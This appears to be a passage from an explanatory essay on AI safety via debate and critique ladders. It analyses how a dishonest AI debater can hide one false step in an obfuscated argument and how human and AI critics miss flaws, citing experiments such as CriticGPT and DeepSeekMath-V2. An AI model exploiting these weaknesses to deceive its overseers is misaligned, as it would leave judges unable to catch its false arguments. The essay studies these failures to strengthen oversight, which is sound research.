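- A ⇒ F, which reads "A implies F".

The debater's two claims, A and A ⇒ F, together imply F, which is false. An implication is false only if its premise is true and its conclusion is false. So if A is true, A ⇒ F is false, and if A is false, A ⇒ F is true. Either way, exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody can tell which without opening the box.

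The debater now supports each claim with two more, using new statements B and C that also have even odds. This gives four leaves:

| Supports | Leaf | False only when |
|---|---|---|
| A | B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| A ⇒ F | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| A ⇒ F | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

When A and C are both true, both leaves that support A are true because their conclusion is true. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is false because C is true and A ⇒ F is false. The last leaf is true because its premise, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F), is false. The other cases work the same way. The four conditions in the right-hand column cover every possibility and never overlap, so exactly one leaf is false. If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

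The debater can repeat this for as long as they like. To support any claim G, they pick a new statement X and claim X ⇒ G and (X ⇒ G) ⇒ G. In ordinary words, these amount to "either G is true or X is false" and "either G is true or X is true". If G is true, both hold. If G is false, exactly one fails, and X determines which. A true claim therefore produces two true claims, a false claim produces one true and one false, and each level doubles the number of leaves without adding a flaw. (Using the simpler pair, X and X ⇒ G, would not guarantee this, because a false X could put a flaw beneath a true G.)

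After ten levels, the tree has 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. Each leaf denies one possible sequence of ten facts, such as one beginning "A is true, C is false". The factoring argument has the same structure, since each interval claim denies one possible location of the factor. In both, the debater denies every possibility, although one of them must be true.

Someone who knew the relevant facts could find the false leaf in ten steps. Whether A is true determines which half of the tree contains the flaw, the next fact determines which quarter, and so on. For anyone who doesn't know those facts, each leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the statements are already unambiguous and the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either.

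The logical version would probably fool few people in ordinary language. If A is about a coin and F is about the safety of a bridge, "if the coin shows heads, the bridge is safe" sounds absurd, though it is logically true whenever the coin shows tails. This is why the recipe requires subclaims that bear on the answer. The construction still proves that a single false step can be equally likely to lie anywhere in a tree, so that the tree's shape gives no clue to the step's position.

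### How much a random sample catches

Suppose the judge can check any leaf correctly but has time to check only k of the 1,024, chosen at random. The chance of catching the false one is then k/1,024. Ten checks catch it about 1% of the time (10/1,024 = 0.98%). A 95% chance of catching it requires 973 checks (0.95 × 1,024 = 972.8). If the judge initially thought there was a 30% chance that the argument was flawed, ten clean checks would lower that estimate only to 29.8%.

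The result is very different if the argument can fail only when at least 5% of its leaves are false. Each random check then has at most a 95% chance of missing, and k checks all miss with probability at most 0.95^k. The judge wants this to be no more than 5%:

0.95^k ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The judge needs only 59 checks, whether the argument has a thousand leaves or a billion. If all 59 are clean, the 30% chance of a fatal flaw falls to about 2%. By contrast, catching a single fatal flaw among a million leaves requires 950,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, if an argument fails only when a fraction e of its leaves are false, about 3/e checks give 95% confidence, which is roughly 300 checks for a threshold of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

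These figures assume a judge who never makes a mistake. If the judge instead wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, 973 checks would produce about ten objections to a completely sound argument and about eleven to one with a single flaw, so counting objections would hardly separate them. For an argument that fails only if at least 5% of its leaves are false, the judge would expect about 3 objections in 300 checks if the argument is sound and about 18 if it has just enough flaws to fail. A judge who rejects such an argument at ten or more objections will usually be right, despite making mistakes and checking only a small sample.

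A severe penalty can make up for a low detection rate only if the judge's errors are much rarer than the flaws. Suppose passing earns a debater one point and ten checks catch the flaw 0.98% of the time. A penalty of just over 101 points then makes cheating a losing strategy. But if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, ten checks fail a sound argument almost 10% of the time. With that penalty, an honest debater would lose about nine points per debate on average and would do better to say nothing.

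Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would reveal any fatal flaw in it. The argument has to be small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many. An estimate of a company's yearly spending from thousands of ordinary receipts is robust, because a few wrong receipts barely change the total. A proof and a claim that a program has no security holes are not robust, because a single flaw can invalidate either one.

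"Small" here depends on how much checking developers can do. A model trained to imitate a human judge could check all 1,024 leaves with little computation, and debate might still verify arguments that are far too long for a person to check. But each extra level doubles the number of leaves and takes the dishonest debater only one more exchange, so forty levels give about a trillion leaves. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that the arguments might have to stay small relative to the computation used in training. They also believed, mainly on the evidence of the physics trees, that many important decisions have no justification that is either small or robust enough.

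### What recursion adds

Irving and colleagues expected debate to do better than random checks because Bob chooses where to look. Debate does do better when Bob can redo the work, as in the prime-counting debate, where he knew the true counts and could trace the lie to a single number.

In the factoring debate, Bob has no such guide. Suppose Alice divides her claim into q subclaims, one of them false, and Bob picks one at random. He picks the false one with probability 1/q. If Alice keeps dividing the false subclaim in the same way, Bob is still on the right path after d rounds with probability 1/q^d. With two subclaims per round and ten rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so the whole debate has the same chance of finding the false leaf as checking one leaf at random.

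Partial knowledge helps, but Bob has to choose correctly in every round. If he has a 90% chance of picking the flawed half each time, he reaches the flaw in ten rounds about 35% of the time, and in twenty rounds about 12%. If his chance is 60%, he succeeds in ten rounds only about 0.6% of the time. Repeating the debate can make up for this when his mistakes are independent. At 90% per round, Bob would need seven ten-round debates for a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. If he guessed at random, he would need 3,067. Repetition helps little if he has the same blind spot every time.

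The payments that Barnes and Christiano added to stop pointless detours make matters worse for Bob if he is guessing. In the ten-level tree, he would pay for about 10,000 branch choices for each flaw he found. He would do better to stop paying, and if Alice does not want to pay either, the debate ends without reaching the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that plain recursive debate either lets false claims win or has to expand the whole tree. Expanding the tree makes the debate safe but removes the saving that recursion was meant to provide.

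### The smaller class of questions that remains

The original hope for debate was much larger. With debaters of unlimited ability, debate could settle any question in PSPACE, and cross-examination extended this to NEXP. Barnes and Christiano knew that real debaters would have limits, but they hoped that a model might still represent a problem compactly even when a full explanation in terms people understand would be exponentially long. The debaters would unpack only the parts in dispute, and the judge could trust an argument that nobody had written out in full.

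One reader of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on what debate has to assume, split this hope into two assumptions. First, every question with a correct answer must have a tree of subquestions in which a person can verify each leaf and each step that combines the answers below it. Second, the debaters must be able to find that whole tree. Even a debater who can find the tree may be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's obfuscated argument.

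Barnes and Christiano replaced the hope with a much lower limit. If the debaters can run only for polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes down one proof whose length grows only polynomially with the question's. Arthur checks it in polynomial time. He may toss coins to decide what to check, and may make a mistake with small probability. For debate, this means that somebody must be able to write out the whole argument in terms the judge understands, and that a full check of it must be feasible.

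This is close to where the 2018 analysis began. A single agent who speaks once already lets the judge answer questions in NP. MA is essentially NP with a checker who may toss coins, and many theorists suspect that the two classes are the same. A second debater can still save the judge time by pointing to a bad line in a written proof, but no longer adds much, if anything, to the range of questions the judge can answer. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* had reached a similar limit from a different worry, that PSPACE requires a judge who accepts claims about huge computations until somebody refutes them. It favored a judge who evaluates each claim on its merits, and predicted that this would yield only NP.

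A reader suggested that both debaters write out detailed arguments in advance and then quote each other's weak passages. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debate might run in practice. It would be limited to arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano stated the MA limit as part of an analogy, without a formal proof. The limit does not set how much of a written argument the judge must examine, so a better protocol within it could still greatly reduce the checking.

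## 2022 to 2025: experiments with critics and with critiques of critiques

From 2022, language models wrote criticism well enough for researchers to measure how often critics miss flaws that somebody can find. This is easier than studying obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can find the flaw. Researchers gave people and models flawed work, counted the flaws they caught, and later tested whether critiques of critiques caught more. Several of the measured miss rates were high, and they would probably be higher for obfuscated work.

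### Helping people find flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They then asked paid readers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Readers who saw eight criticisms written by the model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, in roughly the same time.

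Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they hid in each one. Readers found that flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with help. The instructions had told readers to take enough time to cover every possible criticism in at least 90% of cases. A judge who assumed that they had succeeded would have badly underestimated how often they missed the flaw. Help did not make readers much more likely to accept bad criticisms, since the writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

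Readers working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the summaries that the model had written in the ordinary way, and readers with help found something in 78%. In effect, the unaided readers reported no flaw in the other 46%. If the extra criticisms were sound, at least half of those no-flaw reports were wrong. Many of the extra criticisms were about minor faults, though, and Saunders and colleagues thought some were nit-picking.

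### Detecting bad work without being able to explain it

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect a bad answer with how well it could explain what was wrong. The model wrote two answers to the same question. In one test, the model kept the answer it rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model criticised both answers, and a person kept the one with the less serious valid criticism. If the first method yields better answers than the second, the model can detect some bad answers whose flaws it cannot explain.

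This gap appeared for summaries, and larger models did not narrow it. It also appeared on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model assigns true or false to variables so that every clause in a list holds. A valid criticism only has to name one clause that fails, which anyone can check in seconds. On six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions, using criticisms to pick answers worked better than using the estimates. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the gap reversed because a program with the right answers checked each criticism in the artificial tasks, so the model could guess at a flaw and let the program reject bad guesses.

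A model may sometimes detect that an answer is bad without being able to name a flaw in it. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and know that this labeler often makes mistakes. It could then rightly distrust a summary without having found anything wrong in it. A physicist who rejects an argument because it would allow perpetual motion has a much better reason, but that reason doesn't identify the bad step either.

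The gap affects how a judge should interpret a critic's failure to report a flaw. Suppose a critic correctly classifies 80% of flawed answers as flawed but can identify the specific flaw in only half of those. It then reports a specific flaw in 40% of flawed answers and none in the other 60%. Searching harder might help with the 20% that it wrongly classifies as sound, but in the remaining 40% it already classifies the answer as flawed and can't identify the flaw, as with an obfuscated argument.

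Saunders and colleagues used pairs of honest and misleading summaries to test whether a critic's overall suspicion is more informative to a judge than its specific criticisms. In a simple two-step debate, the judge accepts an answer unless the critic makes a helpful criticism. They simulated this by having a model write several criticisms, then using its rating of the most helpful one to pick the honest summary. Writing more criticisms made the choice more accurate, but never as accurate as using the model's direct estimate of whether each summary had flaws. They warned that the ratings might favour nit-picks over serious flaws, and that larger models might do better. A judge who acted on the estimate alone would have to trust a suspicion they could not check. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not address bad work when a model cannot put the problem into words.

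### Planted bugs and invented bugs

To measure how often critics miss flaws, researchers need to know which work contains them. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. Other contractors then judged whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug, and they agreed with each other more often on this than on whether the critique was good overall.

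The contractors also checked each bug against an AI critic, and were supposed to keep it only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. A bug that the critic misses 10% of the time passes this test only 27% of the time, while a bug that it misses half the time passes about 88% of the time. The test therefore removes mostly easy bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce the test strictly but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

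They used this data to train a critic called CriticGPT by reinforcement learning on human ratings. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. ChatGPT, without special training, also caught more bugs than the reviewers.

Critics that caught more bugs also tended to invent more. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also false alarms and trivial objections. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose among them using a predicted quality score plus an adjustable bonus for length. Raising the bonus made critiques more thorough but less accurate. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. People working with CriticGPT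 invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

A further test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked flawless. Contractors reviewed the answers that CriticGPT flagged, with its critiques in front of them. In 24% of cases they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings. So some of the original flawless ratings were wrong, and the critiques helped to find them. But in about three-quarters of the flagged answers, contractors did not find the problem serious.

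### Why planted flaws may understate the problem

McAleese and colleagues also collected bugs that reviewers had already caught in ordinary model-written code. These were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to find, so a miss rate measured on planted bugs may overstate the miss rate in everyday work.

The figure is probably too low for obfuscated work, because someone can locate every planted bug and explain it in a short comment. McAleese and colleagues noted that complex bugs can be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and that they had not studied such bugs. The programs were also usually short. Training on planted bugs can create new blind spots, since the version of CriticGPT without the search procedure learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

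One of their experiments was closer to an obfuscated argument. They had ChatGPT write many solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, then paired a solution that passed the automatic tests with one that failed. The failed test proved that a solution was wrong, though nobody had located the bug. Contractors had twenty minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code, and critiques from a model did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspected this was because they had searched through many attempts to find the solutions but had the model write each critique in a single attempt. This was an early critic, and they did not test whether a longer search would have helped. Still, the critic did worst on bugs that nobody had inserted deliberately.

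They also tried to measure the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them, and got a confusing result. They trained separate models to estimate whether somebody had tampered with a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A detector's score therefore doesn't reflect every flaw a model can find, and a judge might do better to use both the score and the critiques.

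### Miss rates in 2025 and 2026

Later critics were much stronger on some tasks. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models 18 flawed items and 18 valid counterparts. Several recent models rejected all the flawed items and none of the valid ones. With only 18 items of each type, however, the study's 95% intervals include miss rates and false-alarm rates as high as 18%.

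A model's ability to find one type of flaw is a poor guide to its ability to find another. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models on engineering requirements, which specify what a product must do. The median miss rate was 89% for incorrect requirements but 50% for inappropriate ones. *MARQ* (2026) gave the models engineering knowledge and a structured procedure. For one model, this cut the median miss rate on incorrect requirements from 67% to zero, with a modest number of extra false alarms. For Gemma, another model, the average miss rate on incomplete requirements rose from 10% to 92%. A judge who knew only Gemma's original rate would have greatly underestimated how often the new checker missed incomplete requirements.

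A critic's method also matters. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an AI agent tried to reproduce the results of 111 computational physics papers. It raised 88 substantive criticisms, 85 of them only after running a calculation. Nobody had asked the agent to criticise the papers, so it might have found more by reading if that had been its task. Even so, a critic's report that a paper has no flaws probably deserves less weight if the critic only read the paper than if it redid the calculations.

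Published rates can also make critics look better than they are, depending on what researchers divide by. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reported that errors got past every layer of criticism in 41 of 522 work sessions, or 7.9%, and called this the false negative rate. But the 522 sessions include those with no errors to catch. If only a fifth of the sessions had contained an error, the critics would have missed 39% of those errors. The count also leaves out errors that users failed to notice, and the researchers could not measure how often critics rejected good work.

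When most of the work is flawed, even a fairly good critic will pass a lot of bad work. In late 2025, Google DeepMind used AI to screen attempts at 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and experts then reviewed candidate solutions (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). Of 200 candidates that they graded, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). We can't calculate the screen's miss rate from this figure without knowing how many bad solutions it rejected. But even a decent screen can leave a low success rate. If 98% of solutions are flawed and a critic misses 30% of the flaws, about 94% of the solutions it passes will still be flawed. Models have since become much better at mathematics, so a smaller share of their solutions is flawed before screening.

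Asking for more critiques helps in some cases. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) combined findings from repeated independent readings of scientific and general code. Each additional reading added less, but the researchers found no point at which further readings stopped helping. By contrast, *Critique-Coder* (2025) had a model write ten solutions to each programming problem and then criticise each solution 64 times. Choosing the solution with the most favourable verdicts did not improve results, perhaps because the critiques missed the same errors.

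Different models may miss different flaws. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems into a language that a computer can check. People reviewed the translations, and then models from two companies audited them in turn. The models found no significant problem in 32, mistakes in the translation of 11, and missing assumptions in the published versions of the other 7. The researchers fixed these before release. Nobody has found another translation error since, but nobody knows what fraction of errors the checks missed. By October 2026, AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. The proofs show that these statements are true as translated, but not that they match the original theorems.

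### The critique ladder with people

These experiments mostly used one level of criticism. Wen and colleagues tested whether the higher levels of their critique ladder are easier. Each critic in the ladder reads everything below it and then gives its own answer.

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom worked full-time labelling data. The participants worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions: English reading, Chinese reading, school mathematics, civil-service examination questions and visual puzzles. They worked at different levels of criticism and had up to 20 minutes per question. In all five sets, accuracy rose from answers to critiques and again from critiques to critiques of critiques. In mathematics and English, the researchers added a third level of criticism, and accuracy rose again.

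A higher-level critic might do better only because more people have worked on the question. A third-level critique draws on two answers, two critiques and two second-level critiques, so Wen and colleagues counted it as roughly seven units of work. They compared it with majority votes that took the same amount of work, using seven separate answers, five critiques or three second-level critiques.

| Level | Mathematics | Equal-effort vote | English | Equal-effort vote |
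|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| Critique of critique | 90.6% | 91.1% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Third-level critique | 93.8% | 93.8% | 67.2% | 67.2% |

Adding levels of critique improved accuracy, but in some tasks it had little advantage over voting. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 27 points from answers to third-level critiques, but a vote among seven answers gained about 20 points without any critiques. Third-level critiques beat a vote among three second-level critiques by less than three points, or fewer than two of the 64 questions. In Chinese reading, second-level critiques only tied with an equal-effort vote among first-level critiques.

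Wen and colleagues also checked whether critics were only siding with the majority of earlier answers. In mathematics, following that majority would have been right 87.5% of the time at the third level, while the critics were right 93.8% of the time, so they added some judgement of their own. The average time people took stayed about the same across levels in mathematics and fell in English, from 18 minutes for an answer to 14 for a third-level critique. People also became more confident at each level.

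The results were less regular when people judged critiques written by AI. Wen and colleagues used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, on harder mathematics and English questions. People were less accurate than the models when they answered alone. After reading the models' answers or critiques, they were more accurate than the models had been at the previous level in 10 of 12 comparisons. But going from the second to the third level lowered their accuracy in three of the four settings:

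| Test and model | Answer | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

If each test had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, each of the three drops is a difference of one to three questions. The drops could easily be due to chance, and so could the two-question gain at the top of the human mathematics ladder. These results give little reason to expect accuracy to keep rising as the ladder gets longer.

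### When both critics below are wrong

AI critics did worse than people. Wen and colleagues had models climb the ladder on five standard benchmarks, and in most settings their critiques were hardly more accurate than their original answers. To see why, they sorted the cases by whether the two inputs to a critic were both right, both wrong or one of each, for Google's Gemma2 9B and for Qwen2.5 14B. This is how often the critics gave the right answer:

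| Critic | Both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both inputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, first level | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma2, second level | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma2, third level | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5, first level | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5, second level | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5, third level | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

Second-level critics almost never recovered the right answer when both lower critics were wrong, so shared errors usually passed to the next level. With Gemma2, the recovery rate fell at each level, from 13.6% to 2.7%. When one lower critic was right, second-level critics chose correctly only about half the time.

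A rough calculation shows how little a judge can learn from such a critic's agreement. If every wrong answer after two wrong inputs counts as a missed flaw, and every wrong answer after two right inputs counts as a false alarm, Gemma2's second-level critic misses 95.2% of flaws and raises false alarms on 10.2% of sound work. It endorses sound work 89.8% of the time, which is less often than it misses flaws, so its no-flaw reports would not lower the chance of a flaw. For Qwen2.5 the figures are 98.4% and 97.1%, with the same result. The calculation is slightly unfair to the critics because some may have rejected both wrong inputs and then chosen another wrong answer.

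Following the inputs may not be the only cause of these failures. A question that a model gets wrong twice is probably hard for it, so a third attempt would often fail even if the model saw no earlier answers. The test does not separate the two explanations, but this matters little to the judge, because agreement among the critics is weak evidence that they are right in either case.

Wen and colleagues suggested training critics to identify serious errors and keeping their critiques diverse. *DeepCritic* (2025) had a model merge a critique and a critique of that critique into one text for use in training. This may teach a critic to check itself, but a judge who sees only the merged text cannot see where the two critiques disagreed. By 2026, researchers were also training critics against a model that proposed the work.

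The multiple-choice format may make the ladder look better at finding hidden flaws than it is. If two people choose different options, at least one of them must be wrong, so the next critic knows there is a mistake to look for, whereas someone checking a single long proof has no such warning. The critics could also answer these questions themselves in about 15 minutes, so they did not depend entirely on the critiques. In the tests with human judges of AI work, Wen and colleagues left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, which removed the cases where its errors were most consistent.

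Nobody in the experiments was trying to deceive the critics. People often make different honest mistakes, so comparing two answers can expose them. A dishonest author would look for mistakes that the critics share.

Critics also could not report "no flaw" as a separate verdict. The guidelines let people agree with both inputs but still required them to choose an answer, and the prompts for AI critics required one of the listed options. By contrast, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) prompts a model to look for the first error in a proof, and to say so if the proof is entirely correct. A chain of critiques built from such verdicts would test directly whether a second critic can tell a careful no-flaw report from a careless one.

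## The same hidden flaw in a critique ladder and in a debate

An argument with 16 leaves is small enough to follow through both protocols by hand. A dishonest author starts from a false conclusion and splits each claim in two for four rounds, using the logical construction described earlier. Fifteen leaves are true and one is false, and not even the author knows which. Anyone who examines a leaf carefully can tell whether it is true, but the judge and each critic have time to examine only one leaf each. In practice somebody would check all 16, but the same reasoning applies to trees too large to check in full.

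### Sixteen leaves on the ladder

The first critic picks a leaf and, 15 times in 16, finds it true and reports no flaw. The second critic may know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that the first critic missed a flaw, but cannot identify the false leaf. With one critic, a judge who accepts every argument in which nobody has identified a false leaf will accept this one 94% of the time. A judge who initially put the chance of a flaw at 30% would still put it at 28.7% after the first critic reports none.

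More critics help a little if they check different leaves. If three critics each pick a leaf independently, the chance that at least one finds the false leaf is 1 − (15/16)³, or about 18%. If all three are copies of one model and pick the same leaf, the chance stays at 6%.

The judge also has to act on a single objection. If the judge waits until two of three independent critics have found the false leaf, detection falls to about 1%, which is worse than with one critic. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, saw a similar effect on real proofs: majority votes among a model's repeated checks hardly improved its verdicts, but rejecting a proof as soon as any check found an error improved them steadily. The pipeline in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) likewise accepts a solution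 only if it passes all five runs of the checker. Under this rule, five independent critics would catch the flaw among 16 leaves about 28% of the time.

The judge could instead reject the argument whenever a critic says it has a flaw somewhere. A critic who knows the conclusion is false would then defeat the argument every time. But, as in the physics debates, a critic could also defeat any long honest argument by making the same claim.

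*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of automated proving, uses a strict default of this kind. It instructs the checking model to reject a proof if any check remains unresolved, even if the only concern is a minor one about an essential step. This works when the concern is about a particular step, because the author can repair it and resubmit, but an author told only that there is a flaw somewhere doesn't know what to repair. Strictness has a drawback even when critics name specific errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that further runs of a checker can add objections but never remove any, so a judge who rejects on any one of them will tend to catch more flawed proofs but also reject more sound ones.

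### Sixteen leaves in a debate

In a debate, Alice presents the same argument and Bob, who knows that the conclusion is false, attacks it. In each of four rounds he picks one half of what remains, and the judge then checks the single leaf that is left. Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, so he has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching it. Otherwise the judge sees a true leaf, as in a debate about a sound argument, and sides with Alice. If the judge let Bob win just for saying that there is a flaw somewhere, he could beat every honest opponent too.

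| Protocol and rule | Flawed argument passes | Sound argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder with one critic, rejecting only for a false leaf | 94% | never |
| Ladder with three independent critics, same rule | 82% | never |
| Ladder with three critics who pick the same leaf, same rule | 94% | never |
| Debate ending at one leaf, same rule | 94% | never |
| Either protocol, rejecting for "a flaw somewhere" | never, if a critic objects | whenever a critic objects |

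*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research agenda from Anthropic and New York University in which a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The designers meant this to reduce the damage from obfuscated arguments, since the judge would no longer have to side with Alice because of one true leaf. But Bob could also force an undecided result against a sound argument, which was Barnes's objection to draws. The update's experiments did not test the idea, because the judge had to choose between two answers.

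*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol in which a model defends a claim and a person checks it piece by piece. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. This limits false acceptances whatever the model does, provided that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. If one of an argument's 16 leaves is flawed and each check examines a random leaf, that chance is 1/16. To keep the risk of accepting a false argument below 5%, the judge would need 47 clean checks drawn independently, so it would be quicker to check every leaf once. A judge who needed 47 clean checks but had time for only ten would reject every argument, including sound ones.

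The harm from a wrong rejection depends on what the judge can do next. For *Stellar Colosseum*, a system for mathematical research, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) had two models each write proofs for 300 research-level problems in theoretical computer science. The second model then criticised each of the first model's proofs eight times. If it judged a proof correct in at least five of those critiques, the researchers submitted that proof, and otherwise they submitted the second model's own. This produced correct proofs for 71% of the problems, compared with 55% for the better model alone. The critiques were clearly informative, though neither model had been told to hide flaws. A wrong rejection did limited harm because another proof was ready.

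### Rewards for objecting and for staying silent

The two protocols can give critics very different incentives. In a zero-sum debate, Bob is certain to lose if he concedes but wins one time in 16 if he guesses, so he will object to every argument. The judge therefore learns nothing from the fact that he objected, but Bob always has a reason to keep searching.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes payoffs that would make honest silence worthwhile. A debater gains one point for an objection that the judge finds decisive, loses two if the opponent then appears to refute it, and gets nothing for conceding. This discourages debaters from inventing flaws in sound arguments, but it also discourages Bob from attacking the 16-leaf argument. If he names a random leaf and the judge believes him at first, he gains one point, but 15 times in 16 Alice refutes him and he loses two. He loses about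 0.9 points on average, so he would do better to concede, and the false conclusion then goes unchallenged.

The essay discusses an objection by Vojtech Kovarik, who had argued that the payoffs must be zero-sum. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will point it out if a confused judge would declare a draw, but not if both debaters would lose. Kovarik feared that any departure from zero-sum payoffs could teach debaters not to point out each other's flaws. The essay's author later conceded that the essay gives little reason to prefer the alternative payoffs.

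On a ladder, the reward for silence depends on how developers train the critics. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a working ladder to train a model that writes proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. A second critic, the meta-verifier, judged whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. Apart from a check on formatting, the verifier's reward was

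(1 − |s′ − s|) × R,

where s′ is the verifier's score, s is the correct score and R is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. A verifier that gives full marks to a proof with a true score of 0 earns nothing. Adding the meta-verifier raised the average rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's scores became no more accurate. The second level seems to have made the verifier's objections more truthful without helping it find more flaws.

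Human experts supplied the correct scores at first, but an automatic procedure supplied them in the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviewed only the analyses that reported problems. The proof received a 1 if no attempt found a genuine problem, which could happen with an obfuscated proof. A verifier that later called that proof fatally flawed would get no reward, while one that passed it could get the full reward. Repeated checks help only when the argument is small. Shao and colleagues used up to 64 checks per proof when searching for proofs of the hardest problems. If each check were an independent guess at one leaf, 64 checks would find the flaw among 16 leaves about 98% of the time, but among 1,024 leaves only about 6% of the time.

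The rewards for the model that writes the proofs have a similar gap. It earns up to 0.76 for the proof and up to 0.24 for accurately assessing its own work. If the verifier finds a fatal flaw, the model earns up to 0.24 if it admitted the flaw and nothing if it claimed success. If the verifier misses the flaw, the model earns 0.76 if it admitted the flaw and up to 1 if it claimed success. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgements, so missed flaws were probably rare on their competition problems.

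### What the judge can do with the reports

According to Wen and colleagues, a critique ladder differs from debate mainly in that it need not be zero-sum. The judge can reject both sides and reach an independent answer, or accept an answer that both sides share. This could matter when a critic challenges the wrong leaf. Suppose the first critic claims that leaf 7 is false, and the second correctly replies that it is true but wrongly concludes that the whole argument is sound. The second critic would win a debate decided on leaf 7. On the ladder, the judge can accept the correction and still doubt the conclusion. But the judge needs some other reason to doubt it, and a judge who could find one alone would have less need of critics.

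Critics on this ladder also see the earlier reports, so if those reports list the leaves already checked, later critics can choose new ones. Three critics would then find the flaw 19% of the time, compared with 18% if they chose independently, and sixteen would be certain to find it, compared with 64%. But critics may follow earlier reports instead of adding to them, as AI critics may have done in Wen and colleagues' tests when both earlier answers were wrong. In a debate, Bob also hears everything Alice says, but he can gain only by contradicting her.

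Lin and colleagues try not to give earlier reports too much weight. Their system stores each criticism with the proof it concerns, and they warn that a clean record may only mean the tests were weak. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a proof, even if many reviewers found nothing.

A recursive debate ends with one fact that the judge has checked. If Bob chose blindly, this fact is good evidence about one leaf and very weak evidence about the other 15. Wen and colleagues' ladder ends with an overall opinion that covers all 16 leaves but is hard for the judge to check. A debate can also end this way, as in the Anthropic agenda, where the judge weighs the whole transcript instead of one disputed point. The designers expected this to make the process less brittle, but they also expected that some questions would take a great deal of effort to resolve and that others would perhaps be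 impossible.

### The same problem in iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, copies of a person or model answer the parts of a hard question, and no opponent is assigned to find flaws. Barnes explained in the interview with Filan (2021) that developers train a model to imitate the copies, then train a second model to imitate the person working with the first, and so on. Each new model stands in for a deeper tree of questions.

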